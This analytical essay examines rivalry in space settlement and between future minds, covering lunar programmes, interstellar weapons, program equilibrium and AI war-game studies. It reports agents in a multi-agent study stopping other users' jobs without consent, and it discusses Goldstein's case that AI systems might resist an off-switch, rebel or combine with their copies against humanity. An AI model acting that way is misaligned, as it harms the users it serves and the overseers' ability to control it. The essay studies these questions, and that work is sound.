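The United States and China are going to the Moon separately, each with its own partners. Eight countries signed the American-led Artemis Accords in October 2020. Vietnam became the 78th signatory in late October 2026, according to NASA. Signatories promise to explore peacefully, share scientific data and avoid interfering with one another. SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026) points out that the accords are not binding and cover only governments' civil activities, not companies or armed forces.

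China and Russia lead a rival project for a lunar research station, with its own organization and members. They plan to build a power station for it by 2036. Russia has little recent experience of landing on the Moon, and its only attempt since 1976 crashed in 2023 (Space Daily, *Russia has committed to a joint lunar power station with China*, 2026). China's programme is stronger. Fan and Li (2026) report in *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030* that one rocket will carry the lander and another the crew of three, two of whom will go down to the surface.

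President Trump wants Americans back on the Moon before his term ends in January 2029, but the Bulgarian news site Taralej reported that trouble with the lander may delay this until 2030 or later. The United States and China are both aiming for the south pole, where permanently shadowed craters probably hold ice. The Otago Daily Times quoted Bill Nelson, who ran NASA until 2025, as worrying that China would arrive first and "then say this is ours, stay out".

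This competition looks like that of the 1960s, though with less money and more partners. States cooperate to some extent within each camp, but the camps are divided roughly as they are on Earth. If settlements grow out of these bases, they will begin as outposts of rival states, as the British and French colonies in North America did.

### Deudney's many worlds

Daniel Deudney, who thinks technology has outgrown the state's ability to protect its people, makes the fullest case against space settlement in *Dark Skies* (2020). He first argues that the space age has already done more harm than its admirers admit, because rockets made it possible to bombard distant targets through space, which has made nuclear war more likely.

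Deudney argues that colonists on Mars would sooner or later want independence. Law & Liberty's review *Should We Boldly Go?* notes that he describes relations between the independent worlds in the realist language of anarchy. These worlds would also control enormous amounts of energy and be able to steer asteroids, which he calls "planetoid bombs". The ability to deflect an asteroid from Earth could, in principle, be used to send one towards it. Keeping all this under control might take a single authoritarian government, which Deudney also fears. He wants people to give up settlement for centuries at least, while keeping satellites that help life on Earth.

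The threat of attack by asteroid is weaker than it sounds. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid about 150 metres wide and changed its speed by less than three millimetres a second. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was about ten kilometres wide. Changing the speed of an asteroid that size by a centimetre a second would take a push roughly a million times as hard, and after ten years it would have shifted by less than the width of the Earth. An attacker would therefore need an asteroid that was already going to pass very close to Earth. A critic in The Space Review adds that asteroids are far inferior to nuclear bombs as weapons. This is plainly right for any war a government would want to win, because a missile arrives in half an hour, while an asteroid takes years and its target can push it off course.

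Asteroids would, however, be more effective than nuclear weapons for killing everyone. A ten-kilometre asteroid would strike with thousands of times the energy of all the world's nuclear weapons. Very few governments would want to kill everyone, but Deudney is concerned with centuries in which many more people could do it.

The same critic objects that Deudney never compares the risks of settling space with the risks of staying on Earth. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* gives the usual argument for settlement, which is that people on several worlds could survive a disaster on one. The planetary scientist Ian Crawford takes the danger of anarchy between worlds seriously, but he sees federal government as the remedy and fears that if people wait centuries, they might miss a narrow window for leaving Earth. His *Brightening the Skies* opens with Kant and Alexander Hamilton on the subject.

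Neither side considers when a settlement would stop depending on Earth. A settlement that needed Earth's medicines and computer chips would have too much to lose by fighting it, so the danger Deudney describes would be small for generations. Such a settlement would also be useless as insurance against the loss of Earth, because it would die too. Once a settlement could survive alone, it would have much less to lose from a war.

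### Torres on distance and new species

Phil Torres, a philosopher influenced by Deudney, extended the argument to the stars in a 2018 article in the journal *Futures*. Torres' essay for Nautilus, *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), starts with biology. Each planet would have its own environment, so settlers would evolve into separate species, as animals do on islands. Different groups would also develop different beliefs and institutions. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) sets out the political steps, which follow Hobbes:

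1. There would be a great many such groups, some of them with weapons able to destroy a world.
2. No common government could keep order among them, because its orders and its forces would take years to arrive.
3. Deterrence would not work reliably either, since a victim might not know who had attacked, or might not survive to respond.
4. Each group would therefore have reason to fear the others and to consider striking first.

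Torres concluded that "every second of delayed colonization should be seen as immensely desirable".

Evolution would take many thousands of years to make new species, but gene editing could do it much faster. It is less clear that separate species would become enemies. Most wars have been between groups with the same needs who wanted the same places, and people adapted to the weak gravity of Mars would have little use for land on Earth. The astronomer Milan Ćirković's *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018) calls Torres' Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive".

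Distance also weakens Torres's argument. New Zealand and Chile live under anarchy but are not rivals, because an ocean lies between them and neither has anything the other could profitably seize. Mearsheimer likewise argues that oceans impede conquest. A realist who accepts this should expect light-years to impede it even more, so Torres needs a weapon that makes distance irrelevant.

### What a kilogram can do

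One candidate is simply a lump of metal moving very fast. At a tenth of the speed of light, one kilogram carries about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules:

½ × 1 kg × (3 × 10⁷ m/s)² = 4.5 × 10¹⁴ J

That is roughly 100 kilotons of TNT, about seven Hiroshima bombs. A large power station produces as much energy in five days, though any real launcher would need more because it would waste a good deal of its supply. The fastest spacecraft has reached less than a thousandth of the speed of light, so this weapon would require a much richer civilization.

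The victim's warning time depends on how much later the projectile arrives than the light from its launch. Light takes 3 to 22 minutes to reach Earth from Mars, depending on where the planets are, and a little over four years from the nearest star. The table ignores the time the projectile needs to pick up speed.

| Launched from | Speed, as a share of light's | Flight time | Warning, if somebody sees the launch |
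|---|---|---|---|
| Mars, at its nearest | 10% | 30 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Mars, at its farthest | 10% | 3 hours 40 minutes | About 3 hours 20 minutes |
| The nearest star | 10% | 42 years | 38 years |
| The nearest star | 99% | 4.3 years | 16 days |

Rivalry between Earth and Mars would resemble the Cold War. The shortest warning of an attack would be about as long as a missile's flight from Russia to the United States, and either planet could keep weapons on scattered ships and moons, so each could have a secure second strike. A weapon travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would leave time for four exchanges of messages before impact, whatever the distance, but at 99 per cent of the speed of light there would not be time for one.

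Retaliation between stars would be very slow. A weapon travelling at a tenth of light speed would take 42 years to reach a settlement 4.2 light-years away. If the victim waited for the impact before firing back at the same speed, its weapon would arrive about 85 years after the first launch, when everyone who ordered the attack would probably be dead. The threat of retaliation would deter only people who care what happens to their grandchildren's world, or whose institutions make them act as if they did.

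Distance would affect the verification of treaties most. An inspector on Mars could report to Earth within 22 minutes, so a treaty between the two planets would be no harder to check than one between two countries. A report from the nearest star would take four years to arrive. Delaney and Taylor imagine a bargain between Earth and the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away, in which one party cheats. The other would keep its side for millions of years before finding out, and stopping then would do little to punish the cheater.

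### Attack or defence between the stars

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has drawn opposite conclusions from these facts. *Some Thoughts On Space War And Space Strategy* (2017) argued that anything "stationary and visible is dead". Planets follow known orbits and cannot dodge, so the essay called them "a deathtrap" in a space war and concluded that expanding into space is about the worst thing a nation on Earth could do for its own security. Millidge's 2026 essay, *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, argues that space warfare seems mostly to favor the defender, though Millidge acknowledges not being a physicist.

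Much of the difference depends on whether the attacker wants to hit the target or invade it, because an invasion fleet has to stop when it arrives. Millidge explains, in the 2026 essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), that the attacker's home system can push the ships up to speed, but they must carry their own fuel for braking. To stop from a tenth of light speed, a ship whose exhaust leaves at half that speed needs more than six kilograms of fuel for every kilogram it delivers. The defenders have a whole star's resources already in place.

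The other difference is in the target. An attacker at the nearest star sees Earth as it was four years ago, and its projectile arrives 42 years from now, so it must predict the target's position about 47 years ahead. Astronomers can do this exactly for a planet, but nobody can do it for a spacecraft that changes course at random. A defender can also scatter dust in the projectile's path, where a single gram would hit it with the energy of 100 tonnes of TNT. People spread over thousands of moving habitats are therefore much harder to kill than people living on planets.

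The details of the physics are unsettled. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an anonymous critique of Millidge's 2026 essay, found that the mirror needed to keep a laser beam narrow between galaxies is ten billion times larger than the essay estimated. The critique accepts that the essay's conclusion may still hold. The correction probably helps the defender, whose beams travel a shorter distance.

Taking another star's territory therefore looks extremely hard, while wrecking an undefended planet looks possible. Nuclear weapons created much the same situation on Earth, and the superpowers went on competing. But they had allies to protect and conventional wars to worry about, and each could see the other's gains month by month. Settlements around different stars would have few such reasons to compete, so their rivalry could well be far milder. Torres' fear would still apply in a narrower form, since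 one of a great many settlements might attack for reasons unrelated to gain.

### The race to get there first

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also of Forethought, argue that if settled stars are easy to hold, the time to compete for them is before anyone has settled them. They give the example of Russia, which grew from a modest state in the 1500s to an empire fifty times larger by 1900, partly thanks to better weapons, and still benefits from the land. Space offers far more room for growth, since the Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output. A country or company that used a temporary lead in technology to build industry there could dwarf all the others without attacking anyone.

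The same could happen on a larger scale beyond the solar system. By their estimate, sending a one-kilogram probe to each of the ten billion galaxies within reach, at 99 per cent of light speed, would use less than a minute of the Sun's energy output. If defence is easier than attack there, whoever arrives first may keep what they find permanently. They want states to reach international agreements well before this becomes possible, to avoid an all-out race.

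Rivalry between settlements in space depends partly on whether a leader could keep others out. In an abstract on Forethought's *Our research* page, Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Moorhouse distinguish taking the best orbits and lunar sites from using force, for example by shooting down rivals' rockets at launch. They think there is about an 85 per cent chance that growth in space gives the first mover a big lead that others can recover from, and about a 5 per cent chance that the lead is decisive. These figures are judgements, but a 5 per cent chance of permanent defeat is enough to frighten a government. Orbital interceptors built to stop missiles would be a step towards keeping rivals out by force.

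An advantage for the defence would therefore make relations between settled stars safer but the years before settlement more dangerous. Delaney and Taylor add that colonists might waste much of what they found by burning it to send out ever faster probes, and that easy defence would make it harder to stop a settlement from torturing its own inhabitants.

They propose that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", a machine able to overrule the colony it helps to found. It would enforce a short code against seizing others' property, causing vast suffering or doing anything that might destroy the universe, and it would put a copy of itself on every probe the colony sent out. Otherwise people could live as they liked. This plan would create the night watchman that Mearsheimer says states lack and send it ahead of the settlers. Bostrom's singleton would then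 exist as identical copies around every star.

Delaney and Taylor acknowledge that a mistake in the code might be impossible to correct, that a single bug could affect every colony at once, and that the surveillance would be extensive. They would probably oppose the idea if nobody could guarantee that the machines would enforce only the short code. The plan also has to be in place before the first fast probe leaves, since a probe sent later might never catch up. Rival governments on Earth would have to agree on the code, and trust each other not to launch early, while still living under anarchy.

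## Whether posthuman and artificial minds would still be rivals

A superintelligent nightwatchman on every probe could keep the peace between settlements only if the machines did not become rivals themselves. McIntosh doubts that new kinds of mind would escape rivalry, and calls the hope that posthumans will "evolve past the point of violence" possible "but not likely."

People who expect new minds to continue our rivalry usually conflate three arguments, from inheritance, selection and structure. These arguments rest on different facts, so a designer who prevents one from applying may still face the others.

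### Inheritance, selection and structure

Minds that people make may resemble human ones. Posthumans would start from human genes and brains. Language models, AI systems that learn to produce text, train on an enormous body of human writing, much of it about war. Rendall and colleagues quote the political scientist James Johnson's warning that training on human data risks "baking the biases of states and designers into the algorithmic architecture of weapon systems". Designers could also pass on rivalry through the goals they set. An American system and a Chinese one, each built to serve its own government, would be on opposite sides even if neither was aggressive. But this argument is about what designers are likely to do, and they could choose otherwise. Rendall and colleagues also think AI might be less prone to the emotions and errors that distort human decisions.

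Bostrom warned in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that selection could favour minds we would value less. Some future minds might spend part of their resources on play, art and affection, while others spent everything on growing and copying themselves. If the two groups started out equal in size, and the first grew by 2 per cent a year and the second by 3 per cent, the second would be about 17,000 times as large after a thousand years, without either attacking the other. Bostrom feared that the minds whose lives we would value might dwindle, and thought that only a singleton could reliably prevent it.

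Selection of this kind favours growth, not necessarily aggression. While there is spare energy and room, fighting wastes resources that a competitor would put into growing. Once the spare energy and room run out, one population can grow only at another's expense.

The structural argument is that the security dilemma would apply to new minds whatever they want. McIntosh thinks very intelligent actors could fight by deception alone. An economic collapse or a natural disaster might be chance or an attack. The most successful war would be one that the loser never noticed, so a long period of apparent peace would not reassure anyone.

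If designers made minds with no appetite for power, the argument from inheritance would no longer apply. The argument from selection would also weaken, because selection needs variation, and digital minds, unlike living things, could copy their values exactly and check the copies. Selection would return if one builder made minds with different values, or if the copies changed as they learned. The structural argument is the least affected, because peaceful minds could still be afraid. Each would know its own intentions but would have to guess its neighbour's, and a neighbour built by someone else might not be peaceful.

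### How language models behave when they compete

Researchers cannot yet test posthumans, but they have tested language models as leaders of imaginary states. In January 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published a simulation in which eight copies of a model each governed an invented country for fourteen turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested, which are now outdated, escalated at times, often by building up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most erratic was a raw version of GPT-4, without the later training that makes a model polite and cautious. This gives some support to the idea that artificial minds inherit rivalry from humans, since a raw model mostly continues text as human writers would.

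In 2025 Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered several newer AI models in tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, where they played many rounds against the same opponents. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini models exploited trusting opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even with opponents that took advantage of them. Anthropic's Claude was the most willing to forgive.

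In February 2026 Payne reported 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of nuclear powers in a crisis. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever surrendered or fully gave way. These results are alarming if anyone plans to let such a model advise a president, but they are weak evidence about rivalry between artificial minds. The models had nothing to lose, unlike Kennedy and Khrushchev, who both made concessions in the Cuban missile crisis. They were also playing roles from a kind of story in which leaders seldom back down.

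In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied something much closer to how people use AI. They gave agents, models that can act on a computer for a user, something to share. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each wanted a queue of jobs run on an overnight computing budget that could not cover them all. In another, four programmers wanted their changes merged into shared software before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic.

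Each user had a separate agent, and the agents could exchange messages. For comparison, a single coordinator served every user. The researchers ran most scenarios 20 times under each arrangement. The table shows results for two Anthropic models as percentages of the best achievable outcome.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
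|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In a fourth setting, where groups ordered food or booked trips together, the coordinator honoured one member's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Most of the failures were not rivalry, though a structural realist might like these figures because a single authority did better than agents without one. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, somebody had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the request in view only 47 to 67 per cent of the time when it went ahead.

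The closest the agents came to aggression was stopping or shrinking another user's job without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this about four to seven times per run, Sonnet 5 agents about six times in ten runs, and Opus 5 agents never. All the agents faced the same scarcity and had no authority over them, so the difference came from the models. This counts against the idea that the situation alone determines how minds behave.

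Standing instructions also worked without a coordinator. Giving every agent in the clinic three of them, such as never to offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit, raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, well above its rate with a coordinator. However, Paliskara and colleagues studied agents with no reason to fear one another. An agent could lose a job or an appointment, but nobody could conquer it or switch it off, so the results are very weak evidence about the politics of minds that had to worry about survival.

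### Promises written in code

The structural argument depends on ignorance. A government cannot open its leaders' minds for inspection, but anyone with a copy of a computer program can read it. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed what this could do to a prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose once, at the same moment, whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual textbook numbers, the payoffs are:

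| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Whatever B does, A gains by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1, though both could have had 3 by cooperating.

Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing. Both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. The two programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If B switches to any other program, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. The same is true for A, so neither player can gain by switching, and the pair of programs is an equilibrium. Cooperation here doesn't require goodwill, a second round or a court.

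The bargain failed because a state about to build superintelligence could not bind itself to share with its declining rival afterwards. If programs made the decisions, the rising state's program could contain an instruction to hand over half after the shift, however strong that state had become. The declining state could read the instruction beforehand and would have no reason to attack early. Jervis worried that leaders cannot bind their successors, but a program would bind them as long as nobody could replace it.

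Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure with all the others working against it. In the bargain between the two states, that covers every split both would prefer to war, so the theorem does not determine which one they should choose. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because defecting is a best response to a program that always defects.

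### Why readable code may not be enough

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call equilibria that rely on Tennenholtz's trick "very brittle". Two laboratories that wrote the same peaceful policy would defect against each other if their wording differed by even a comma.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that responds to another program's behaviour instead of its text. It usually simulates how the other program would treat it and does the same. Occasionally it cooperates without simulating, which stops two such programs from simulating each other for ever. If it did this 5 per cent of the time, an opponent that always defected would receive an average payoff of 1.2, compared with 3 for cooperating.

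It is harder to prove that the code shown is the code that is running. Tennenholtz assumes that both players submit their programs to one computer. If the players were states, that computer would itself be a small common authority. Engineers can build chips that sign a record of the software running on them, but then each side has to trust the chip's maker. An advanced AI is also much harder to read than a one-line program, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers or more, which even its developers only partly understand.

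Inspecting one machine would not be enough, because a mind could bind itself in public while an unbound copy was stored in a secret data centre. A file would be much easier to hide than the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme was. But a hidden copy would need chips to run on, so controlling chips might limit what it could do.

Programs can also make threats as binding as promises. Rendall and colleagues note that binding commitments would create openings for coercive diplomacy as well as for cooperation. The prisoner's dilemma shows how. Suppose A moves first, with a program that cooperates 40 per cent of the time if B is certain to cooperate, and otherwise always defects. B averages 1.2 by cooperating and gets 1 by defecting, so B cooperates and A averages 4.2. If both players submit that program, neither is certain to cooperate, so both defect and get 1. Minds that could bind themselves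 would therefore have a reason to race to do it first, and if two of them made unbreakable threats, neither could back down at the last moment as a bluffer can.

Some bargains fail because each side has information it doesn't want to reveal. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends program equilibrium to players with private information, using programs that decide what to disclose based on the other side's program. That might have helped in 1946, when the Soviet Union could not reveal a mine or a laboratory without also revealing a target. Each side would still have needed a way to prove which program it was running.

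### War between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) applies Fearon's theory of war to a conflict between people and AI systems whose goals clash with theirs. He considers only systems of roughly human power, because weaker ones would pose little danger and vastly stronger ones would not bargain with us, just as we do not bargain with ants. He argues that AI systems could go to war without a state of their own, since most wars today are civil wars. Goldstein thinks governments may well treat AI systems as slaves, which would give the systems a strong reason to rebel.

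In this version of the theory, war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, say 20 per cent. If both sides think the odds are even, each expects to get 40 per cent of the original value by fighting. A deal would save the 20 per cent that war destroys, so both could do better by agreeing to one. But if each side is 70 per cent sure of winning, each expects to get 56 per cent. No division can give both of them that much, so they fight.

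Goldstein expects this sort of disagreement for several reasons. Nobody can tell from a test score how an AI system would perform in a war, and no such war has happened to learn from. Many people will also assume that a machine would always be docile. Power would shift quickly as AI improved, and deals on the most obvious issues would shift it further. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI system and gaining the right to improve itself would strengthen it, so any compromise would leave one side more exposed.

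Goldstein's most original point is that such a war might have no obvious stopping point for either side. Human enemies often limit a war without a formal agreement by stopping at lines that both can recognize, which the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points. China and the United States, for example, fought each other in Korea but did not attack each other's territory. Each side may also spare the other's cities partly to protect its own. AI systems, however, might have no cities or civilians, biological weapons would not harm them, and their data centres might stand in the middle of human cities.

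The proposed remedies include better measurement of what AI can do, limits on how fast it improves, trade, and legal rights for AI systems. Goldstein also suggests giving them a territory, such as Antarctica, so that any war could be over a border.

The idea that AI systems would take the same side is the least convincing part of the argument, because systems working for rival governments could have as much reason to fight one another as to fight us. However, Tennenholtz's technique works best between exact copies, and companies run thousands of copies of the same model. Copies might be able to trust one another in a way that people could not share, so a technique that reduced rivalry among machines could also help them combine against humanity. Goldstein recommends keeping a wide range of AI designs, partly to make this harder. The danger does not look immediate, since the teams in *Worse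 Together* were copies of one model and had trouble even with a takeaway order.

### Whether there would be anything to fight over

Posthuman and artificial minds might have no reason to fight, because there would be plenty for everyone. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that cooperating is more rational than competing for a larger share when cooperation leads to abundance. If a country with a quarter of the world economy kept its share while the whole economy grew tenfold, it would produce two and a half times as much as the entire world does today, which is more than it could gain by conquering everyone now. They add that richer people will pay more to avoid catastrophes. They do not think any of this is guaranteed, and by default they expect the United States and China to compete, perhaps by sabotaging each other.

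The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues in *The Mirage of Abundance* that AI cannot end scarcity. According to his University of Bergen staff page, he studies goods whose supply is hard or impossible to increase, such as pristine nature, city housing, attractive jobs and high status. High status is scarce because people can have it only relative to others. Economists have reached similar conclusions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that as machines meet more of people's needs, people will put more value on status and on things that machines cannot multiply, such as live theatre. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) argues that falling costs alone do not create abundance, because access to whatever stays scarce still depends on ownership and purchasing power.

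The reply is right about scarcity, but scarcity need not lead to war. Markets and courts settle most disputes over goods such as theatre tickets, housing and jobs. Military strength, the scarce good that matters most between states, is valuable only relative to a neighbour's, so two rivals cannot both have the advantage, however rich they become. Germany grew richer every decade before 1914, but its generals still feared Russia's railways. Abundance would remove some reasons for conquest, but it would not remove that fear.

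Artificial minds could also use up abundant resources much faster than people do, because they can copy themselves. If a population of machines used all the sunlight reaching the Earth and doubled its energy use every year, it would need the Sun's entire output after 31 years. If it doubled every 25 years, it would reach that point in nearly eight centuries. Slower growth only postpones the shortage, and a population that limited its own copying would need some assurance that its neighbours were doing the same.
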